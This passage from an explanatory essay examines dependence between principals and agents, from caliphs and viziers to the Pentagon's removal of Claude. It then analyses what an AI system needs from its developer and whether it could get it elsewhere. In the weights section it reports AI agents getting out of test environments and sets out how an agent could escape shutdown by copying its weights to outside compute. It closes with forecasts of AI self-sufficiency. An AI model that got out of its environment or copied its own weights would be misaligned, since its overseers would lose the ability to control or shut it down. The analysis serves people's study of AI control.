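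Blaydes and Chaney found statistical support for their argument, but the two regions differed in other ways that could also affect how long rulers lasted. Many European kingdoms came to pass the crown to the eldest son. The commanders at Samarra could choose among brothers and cousins, so they could always find a replacement easily. The cause might also run partly in the other direction, since a king who feels secure can more easily accept limits on his power.

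The length of a reign is also an imperfect measure of a ruler's control over servants. Some kings may have lasted because they had little power worth taking. Others may have fallen to invaders or relatives even if their servants were loyal.

### Loyalty against ability

A ruler who can't be sure of keeping able servants dependent may hire less able ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why this can make sense. In their model, a plotter tries to bribe the ruler's chief minister, or vizier. A competent vizier can better judge whether the plot is likely to succeed, and so whether he would gain by betraying the ruler.

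Suppose the plotter offers the vizier 60 for betrayal and the ruler promises him 100 for loyalty, payable only if the ruler survives. Weak and strong plots are equally common, and if the vizier stays loyal, the ruler survives 90% of the weak ones and 40% of the strong ones. A vizier who can't tell them apart expects 65 from staying loyal, so he always refuses the bribe. An able vizier, who can tell them apart, expects 90 from loyalty when the plot is weak but only 40 when it is strong, so he accepts the bribe when the plot is strong. The ruler would have to promise him more than 150 to prevent this.

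A weak ruler is in the worst position, because a promise of future reward is worth little if the ruler may not live to keep it. Egorov and Sonin conclude that insecure dictators are especially likely to hire mediocre viziers, although they often need good advice the most. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called this a toy model, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates.

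The model may also help to explain why rulers liked to hire unpopular outsiders. A duke who hired an able nobleman had to worry that a rival would make him a better offer. Oppenheimer could judge a plot just as well, but the duke's enemies would probably not have kept him in office. The duke could therefore hire an able servant with less risk of betrayal, as long as his enemies still hated that servant.

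Servants become less reliable if they can expect to work for the next ruler. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who may lose a post under one dictator and get another when that dictator falls. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, so dictators who care a great deal about good economic management hire more competent people and lose power sooner. As at Samarra, loyalty depends on whether the servant's position can survive a change of ruler.

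In Egorov and Sonin's model, the danger comes from an outside plotter. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes newer work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the servant may try to seize power himself, as the mamluks did in Egypt. The ruler first decides whether to have a right-hand man at all. A very incompetent ruler often does best without one, because buying off a possible usurper would cost more than the help is worth. The same is true when the rewards of power are so large that any right-hand man would be tempted to seize it.

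Most rulers in this model choose a deputy who is competent enough to be useful but not competent enough to be dangerous. Gehlbach's example is Joseph Stalin, who relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, a less brilliant man than Stalin's rival Leon Trotsky. More competent rulers can accept more competent deputies because they are more likely to win if the deputy challenges them. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, worked for years with İsmet İnönü, a gifted general and diplomat who later succeeded him as president. Gehlbach considers such partnerships rare because they require an able ruler who is also lucky enough to find the right deputy.

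## What do recent disputes between partners who needed each other show?

Caliphs and sultans relied on servants who had little outside their service. Modern governments rely more on companies, which have other customers and can sue the government. In 2025 and 2026 the US government fell out with two companies that it could not immediately replace. The rocket company SpaceX was its only American means of sending astronauts to the International Space Station, and the AI developer Anthropic supplied the only AI model on its classified military networks. The government backed away from its fight with SpaceX but not from its fight with Anthropic. Around the same time, another AI developer, OpenAI, became less dependent on Microsoft for computing power without breaking with it. Companies and officials, not AI models, made all the decisions in these disputes.

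### SpaceX and the Dragon capsule

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had been a close adviser to President Trump until shortly before they quarreled. On June 5, 2025, after Musk had attacked the president's budget bill, Trump wrote on social media that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately, but he dropped the threat within hours.

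SpaceX held about $22 billion in federal contracts, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. One of them, worth roughly $5 billion, paid for Dragon flights to the space station. Fortune's *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent* (2025) explains that NASA had few alternatives. Boeing's Starliner capsule had carried astronauts only once, in 2024, and the flight went so badly that its two passengers waited more than nine months and came home in a Dragon. The only other option was Russia's Soyuz, for which the United States had paid tens of millions of dollars per seat before Dragon began flying crews in 2020. At the time of the dispute, each three-seat Soyuz carried one American under a seat exchange with Russia.

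The armed forces depended on SpaceX almost as heavily. SpaceX carried out 138 of the 145 American launches in 2024, as Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* reports. The Space Force had tried to avoid relying on one company by also hiring United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Boeing. But that company's new rocket, Vulcan, ran years late, which made the Space Force more dependent on SpaceX, and it moved two navigation satellites from Vulcan to SpaceX to reduce the backlog. For its most important missions between 2027 and 2032, the Space Force expected to give SpaceX 28 launches, United Launch Alliance 19 and the newcomer Blue Origin 7. Canceling SpaceX's contracts would have severely slowed military launches but not stopped them.

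SpaceX also sold private Dragon flights, one of which was due the following week. Carrying out Musk's threat to retire the capsule would therefore have cost the company more than necessary, because it would have lost both NASA and its private customers. SpaceX could instead have refused to fly for NASA and kept the private customers.

Trump's threat lasted longer. The White House soon ordered the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts. People familiar with the order told Reuters the aim was to let the administration retaliate quickly if Trump chose to, and one called the review "political ammunition." The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025), said the purpose was to find waste. In July, about six weeks after the first posts, the Journal reported that officials had decided they could not cut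 most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed them.

Neither threat was credible, because carrying it out would have badly hurt the side that made it. The government could put pressure on SpaceX with less harm to itself by withholding work it had not yet awarded. Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for the company in Golden Dome, a planned missile-defense system.

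The quarrel between Trump and Musk is a poor test of how much either could have extracted from the other, because neither man attached clear terms to his threat. Trump did not offer to leave the contracts alone in return for a particular concession, and Musk did not ask for better pay or a longer contract. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, both sides knew exactly what wording they disagreed about.

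### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reached classified networks through a partnership with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. According to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, no other leading AI model had done so before. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reports that in February 2026 Claude was still the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, and that US forces had used it during the January raid against Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

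Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms for the military, but it would still not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Pentagon officials argued that the two limits left too many gray areas to be workable, and that no vendor should insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses of an important tool. They also feared that a heavily restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Axios adds that existing surveillance law did not account for AI, which could help the Pentagon learn far more from the personal information it is already allowed to collect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief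 executive, said the limits applied to broad areas of use and gave the company no role in operational decisions.

The threat to cancel the contract could not hurt Anthropic much by itself, because the contract was worth $200 million, less than 1.5% of the company's annual revenue of $14 billion. The Pentagon therefore also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Businesses that wanted to work with the military would then have to stop using Claude in that work, and perhaps altogether. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest American companies were its customers, so the label could cost it much more than the Pentagon's own purchases and worsen its alternatives to working with the Pentagon.

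A senior Pentagon official admitted to Axios that getting rid of Claude would be very painful, and said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing it to do so. Another source said some defense officials had been frustrated with the company for a while and welcomed a public fight.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, using dates from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include the term "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

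On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. He allowed six months for the handover to another provider. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes his promise that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech." Hegseth made his formal finding on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2.

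In practice, the label seemed to apply more narrowly than Hegseth had first announced. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* that Amodei read the official notice as banning only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other AI providers and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single one.

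The dispute also brought Anthropic new customers. Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week of the formal announcement. But it later told a court that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned public offering.

### Getting Claude out of the Pentagon

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified use in Anthropic's place. But the Pentagon still had to approve the new models for secret networks and rebuild whatever its staff had built around Claude. A senior official had told Axios in February that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

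A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times described how difficult the change looked to insiders. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps select targets, relied on many instructions and automated tasks built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as change the model. Palantir's Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

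Many of the people who had put work into using Claude worked for the Pentagon. Developers had built agents to search huge amounts of data and would lose them in the move away from Claude. Some staff went back to sorting data by hand in Excel. Others moved slowly, and an information chief at one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months were up. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and leaving Claude in a way that would let them return quickly. A principal may thus have trouble carrying out a threat even after its leaders have accepted the disruption, because the staff whose work is disrupted can stall.

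Most of them complied anyway. One official said nobody wanted to end a career over the issue. Because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the phase-out, the military did not lose the model immediately. Sources told Reuters that American forces were still using it in the conflict with Iran after the ban.

Other suppliers took time to replace Anthropic. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April generals and commanders were calling small AI companies. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On August 31 it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's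 enterprise genAI portal*).

On September 10, eight days after the Pentagon's own 180-day limit had passed, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others and that the rest should follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago." Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations.

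It is still unclear when Claude left Maven. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as March 20 that his service would not use Claude in Maven. But the Pentagon was still testing replacements for classified systems in June, and Sankar described the change in October without saying when it had happened. These accounts could all be true if different parts of the military stopped using Claude at different times, with most of Maven stopping in the summer.

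Michael and Sankar, who described the change as painless, both had reasons to do so. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells Maven. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Before the change, one contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael and the contractor may have been describing different versions, since AI companies release new models every few months.

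One official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. But the official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude itself.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports Lin's view that the Pentagon was free to pick another AI supplier but had no legal basis for the broader measures. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling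 it a risk, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to lift its limits. The majority took seriously the concern that an overly restricted model might shut down without warning and cause an important operation to fail. It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions.

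Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, calling the label a pretext and a danger to every defense contractor. Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still expected the full court to take the case, because it had overturned similar rulings in favor of the executive branch three times since 2018.

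The judges disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier for its terms, but not about whether it may stop buying from that supplier. By the time either court ruled on the label, most of Claude's classified work had probably moved elsewhere. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to bring Claude back.

### OpenAI and its one cloud provider

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for compute, the chips and data centers it uses to train and run its models. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The arrangement gave OpenAI more compute than it could have afforded alone and gave Microsoft early access to models that it later built into its products. As those models became popular, OpenAI needed more capacity than Microsoft was willing or able to build. Microsoft, meanwhile, came to depend on a supplier that wanted other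 partners.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their exclusive arrangement in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy it elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. On the same day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build data centers with partners including the database company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

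OpenAI also wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company so that it could raise money more easily. This required Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft could hold up the change and ask for something in return. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior and asking federal regulators to review the companies' contract. Microsoft could rely on that contract, which still had years to run. Neither side carried out a threat, and in October 2025 they announced a new agreement.

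Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could buy it from anyone. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also received rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and about 27% of the restructured company, a stake the two firms valued at about $135 billion. Within a week, OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years.

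The two companies announced further changes to their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud provider, and new OpenAI products normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first, but OpenAI may sell its products through any provider. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, though the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own.

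OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft without leaving it. Its demand was growing so fast that it could send much of the new work elsewhere and keep the existing work with Microsoft. Microsoft also found an alternative, and by March 2026 it was working with Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

The shareholding also gives Microsoft a reason not to use its remaining leverage too harshly. If Microsoft withheld computing and OpenAI's value fell by $10 billion, Microsoft's stake would lose about $2.7 billion. Japanese carmakers gave their suppliers a similar assurance by buying stakes in them. But Microsoft might still withhold computing if it stood to gain more in its own business than it would lose on its OpenAI shares.

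### Why one threat collapsed and another went ahead

The US government depended on a single supplier in both of its disputes, but it had much better substitutes for Claude than for Dragon. Three other AI companies were already selling similar models to the Pentagon for unclassified work. The main obstacles to using them on secret networks were rebuilding and certification, and the Pentagon controlled certification itself. Starliner, the alternative to Dragon, was not safe to fly in June 2025, and certification could not have changed that. The government had paid for Starliner and a second heavy rocket years earlier, but neither was ready when it might have needed them.

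The Pentagon also made its threat easier to carry out by allowing six months to replace Claude, whereas Trump and Musk had both threatened to act suddenly. Suppose a principal without its supplier loses 10 a month until a replacement works. It would lose 600 over a five-year wait and 70 over a seven-month wait. If the old supplier keeps working during those seven months, the only loss comes from the move itself, and might be 20. The Pentagon was close to this last case, since its payoff during the dispute barely fell while Claude was still running.

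That depended on Anthropic's cooperation. If the company had switched Claude off on February 27, the Pentagon would have lost its only classified AI model just before a war with Iran. Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat. Anthropic also had other reasons to cooperate. A sudden cutoff would have alarmed its other customers and strengthened the Pentagon's case that relying on Anthropic was dangerous. A supplier with no other customers, no reputation to protect and no court to turn to would have had less reason to help the Pentagon replace it.

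The Pentagon had another reason to follow through, because it was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Axios noted that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic set the tone for those talks. Like Schelling's unions, the Pentagon could accept a loss in one dispute for the sake of the others. The 17 former officials likewise described the label as an unconstitutional warning to other suppliers. Trump's threat to SpaceX had little value as a warning to others, since few other companies could do what SpaceX did.

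However, the Pentagon's threat failed to make Anthropic drop its two limits. The Pentagon had to accept the drawbacks of carrying out the threat and look for better terms elsewhere. OpenAI at first accepted the demand for wide freedom of use, but it soon added surveillance limits like the ones Anthropic had wanted, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced heavy criticism inside and outside the company, Scientific American reports. Replacing an agent removes that agent's leverage over the principal, but the next agent may want some of the same things.

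### How long does it take to stop needing someone?

In each dispute, the apparent dependence on one partner largely reflected how long a replacement would take and how much it would cost. Replacement times varied widely. The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified AI work in six and a half months, far less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for certification. OpenAI gained a free choice of providers through about nine months of formal agreements, but only after more than five years in an exclusive arrangement, and the new data centers take years to build. NASA still had no second American capsule for crews in June 2025, five years after Dragon's first flight with astronauts.

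Estimates made during a dispute may be biased, because the people who know most about a system usually have a stake in keeping or replacing it. Contractors and staff who liked Claude expected its removal to be slow and wasteful, while officials who had ordered the removal described the result as excellent. The move took less time than expected, which suggests that some early estimates were too pessimistic or that the Pentagon sped up its usual procedures once its leaders made the change a priority. The shorter time does not prove that the new systems worked as well as Claude.

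Alternatives are easiest to arrange before a dispute. Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the leading AI company changes so often. Lockheed Martin had spread its work among several models and expected to lose little by dropping Claude. The Space Force's experience with Vulcan is less encouraging, since a nominal second supplier offers no protection. The principal has to give the second supplier enough real work to find out whether it can do the job.

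## What does an AI system need from its developer, and could it get it elsewhere?

When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, Anthropic kept running the model for its other customers. A model that lost its developer would be in a weaker position, because it cannot sign a lease or buy chips as a company can. To keep working, it needs compute, electricity, people to maintain the machines, and somewhere to store its weights, the numbers that make it up. It also needs updates to keep up with newer models. A system can need all this without wanting anything, just as a car needs fuel. Different parties control these resources, and losing some would stop the system at once, while losing others would take months to matter.

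### Compute

A model produces an answer only while chips are calculating it, so withholding compute stops the model immediately. The developer can withhold it by shutting down the programs that run the model. But developers often rent their compute, so the owner of a data center may be able to cut off both the developer and the model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies own the data centers and chips that run Anthropic's models. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases.

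Anthropic gets some of its computing power from a competitor. In May 2026 it rented Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has its own AI business. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk said SpaceX could take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but that it is unclear whether the contract says so. SpaceX may not need such a clause, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the company's stock-market filing, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. The filing also describes payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk later called the deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX might need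 the compute back.

With 90 days' notice, a developer has some time to move its work. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. The host would also lose $1.25 billion a month until it found another use for the chips.

Chipmakers' leverage takes effect more slowly. In Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, an academic describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as having "almost a monopoly." If TSMC stopped deliveries, existing chips would keep working, but the developer would be unable to expand and would later have trouble replacing failed chips.

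How easily a model could find other compute depends on how many copies have to run. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a single server with eight GPUs. The weights filled about two-thirds of the GPUs' memory, and the server completed a benchmark of 1,319 math problems. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 such GPUs for a production service, according to Northflank, a company that sells hosting.

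The largest data centers are thousands of times bigger. The research group Epoch AI estimates their computing power from the electricity their computers can draw. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About four in five of Epoch's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

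A model that lost its developer's machines could keep running in a few copies on servers that many companies could rent, but those copies could not serve millions of people. A system that is indispensable because thousands of businesses use it all day needs computing power on a scale that only a few companies can supply.

### Weights

Storing the weights is cheap by comparison. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about three and a half hours.

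A developer can permanently end a model by deleting it only if nobody else has a copy. The developer can lose control of the weights in an afternoon if someone copies them, and may never regain it, because nobody can prove that every other copy is gone.

Spreading work among several hosts makes this control harder to keep. Every data center that runs a model has to hold its weights, so a developer with four hosts has at least four places to guard. The developer depends less on any one host but runs a greater risk that someone will steal a copy.

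An AI agent might also copy its own weights. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gotten out of test environments. An agent that reaches outside computers while its weights stay with the developer still stops when the developer shuts it down. To escape that control, it would need a copy of its weights on someone else's machines and enough compute there to run them. A home computer would not be enough. 问舟 (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site IThome, estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, takes about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than consumer graphics cards can hold.

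### Updates

A model that never receives another update won't get worse, but it will fall behind newer models. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and is about the same size, with further training on coding and long tasks. 问舟 reports that K3 scored 0.9% above the average model on Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents by how they perform for real users, and that K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above it. K3 was worse than average at running computer commands reliably, and K3.1 Pro was clearly better than average.

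The gap between closed models and those with public weights roughly indicates how long a frozen model would keep its advantage. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. If these gaps persist, within a year anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best.

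A system may remain hard to replace in a particular job even after a rival outscores it on benchmarks. Pentagon staff, for example, had built tools and habits around Claude that they would have had to rebuild for a rival. Withholding updates therefore makes an AI system less indispensable, but only gradually, and the developer is left with an aging product in the meantime.

Someone else could provide the updates, but only with access to the weights and a great deal of compute. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models, compared with $2.4 billion to serve its customers. By that measure, continuing to improve a model without its developer would be much harder than keeping it running.

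### Electricity and upkeep

A data center also needs cooling, water and network links, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains. A power cut stops the chips once any backup supply runs out, and without cooling they soon overheat. A lack of repairs does harm more slowly, because parts fail one by one.

When developers train a model, all the chips speed up and slow down together. A power executive told Fortune (2026) that a gigawatt site's power demand can drop by half and recover every few seconds, a swing comparable to the demand of half of Boston. These swings wear out the machinery connected to the site, so skilled people have to keep repairing it.

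The local utility can cut off the power, but doing so may harm everyone on the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when one data center disconnected from a grid that covers 13 states. It adds that a data center can be ready in a year, while new energy infrastructure may take a decade.

Some developers are building their own power plants to avoid the wait. Owens and Bazilian (2026), in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, expect a meaningful share of new data centers to supply some or all of their own power by 2030. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors know little about how reliable such sites will be. A private power plant frees the data center from the utility, but it still needs fuel and mechanics to keep its generators running.

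### Needing a developer, a host or anyone at all

An AI system depends on its developer as long as nobody else can run it. If others have its weights, it depends instead on any people willing to provide the machines. Even if it controlled its own machines, it would still depend on humans as long as they mined the materials, made the chips and repaired the power lines. Similarly, the soldiers at Samarra stopped needing any particular caliph but still needed the treasury.

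Hosts together have as much power over a model as its developer once had, because the model stops if they all refuse to run it. Each host alone has very little, because if 999 out of a thousand refuse, the last one can still keep the model running. Edgeworth's two Crusoes similarly undercut each other's bargaining position when both wanted to hire a Friday.

A government can make hosts within its reach act together. Oracle reportedly canceled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under US pressure, according to news that ran alongside TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hosts in other countries might ignore such pressure or profit by taking the business.

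### A model its developer cannot recall

Moonshot gave up control of K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, when it published them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Moonshot can stop offering the model through its own service, but it cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page includes a few lines of code for running the model. The model comes with Moonshot's own license, which may deter businesses that fear a lawsuit but cannot disable a copy. TechNode reports that Huawei has also adapted its chips to run the model, so American chipmakers could not stop its use by refusing to sell theirs.

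K3.1 Pro no longer depends on its developer, Moonshot, to keep running, but it depends as much as ever on human hosts. Each copy runs on a machine that somebody owns, powers and pays for. If every host shut it down, the weights would remain on thousands of disks, but no copy would be running. Moonshot keeps some influence through updates, since users who want a better version will probably look to Moonshot first. Others can train the model further, but few have the compute to do much.

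Hosts can easily replace K3.1 Pro. It ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena but 13th overall, and its users can switch to another model. Its release therefore shows how a developer's control can end, but little about how an indispensable system would behave afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not made the weights of their strongest models public, so these models still depend on their developers and the hosts those developers have chosen.

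### When could AI do without people?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for when AI systems would no longer depend on humans at all. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build more data centers and power plants.

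Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. His median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never will.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra believes these robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which remains difficult for robots. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned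 other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

If manufacturers built 10,000 capable robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million in total after ten years and would pass 100 million during the fourteenth. Cotra expects an AI population of reasonable size to need millions of bodies, so yearly doubling might be fast enough if it has already begun. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, but he doesn't think anyone has a good enough prototype yet.

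His doubts come partly from writing about simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. The self-driving car company Waymo also has working technology but still needs years to expand.

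Lee emphasizes repair because a human body can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. If 10 million robots each needed an hour of human repair a week, that would take 250,000 full-time workers. Robots could repair one another only once they were good at delicate and unpredictable work. Lee also expects companies to prefer cheap specialized machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. Someone would still have to be at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space when a machine got stuck.

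Other work suggests that people will be needed at the start even if AI improves very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that humans would have to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots, perhaps with AI systems directing the work, so growth would begin fairly gradually and then accelerate. In a study of robot production, Epoch AI also expects robots that help build robots to become important only after companies have deployed many capable robots.

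Cotra and Lee also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. The blogger dnhkng similarly notes that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing its technology. Those figures are better evidence of how long such machines take to invent than of how long AI systems would take to learn to maintain existing ones.

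Cotra expects AI companies to collect this knowledge while the workers are still there. Chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so a system that learned the workers' jobs would be very profitable. A sufficiently intelligent system could also read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is less sure that it would be profitable, because he suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and that experts' knowledge is the bottleneck.

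AI systems may be able to become self-sufficient without robots. Cotra thinks very advanced systems might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

Nobody has yet measured how many people today's AI systems need, so both forecasts rest largely on analogy and judgment. Cotra guesses that the number is in the tens of millions. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people it requires and track how that number changes.

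### Fewer people, more easily controlled

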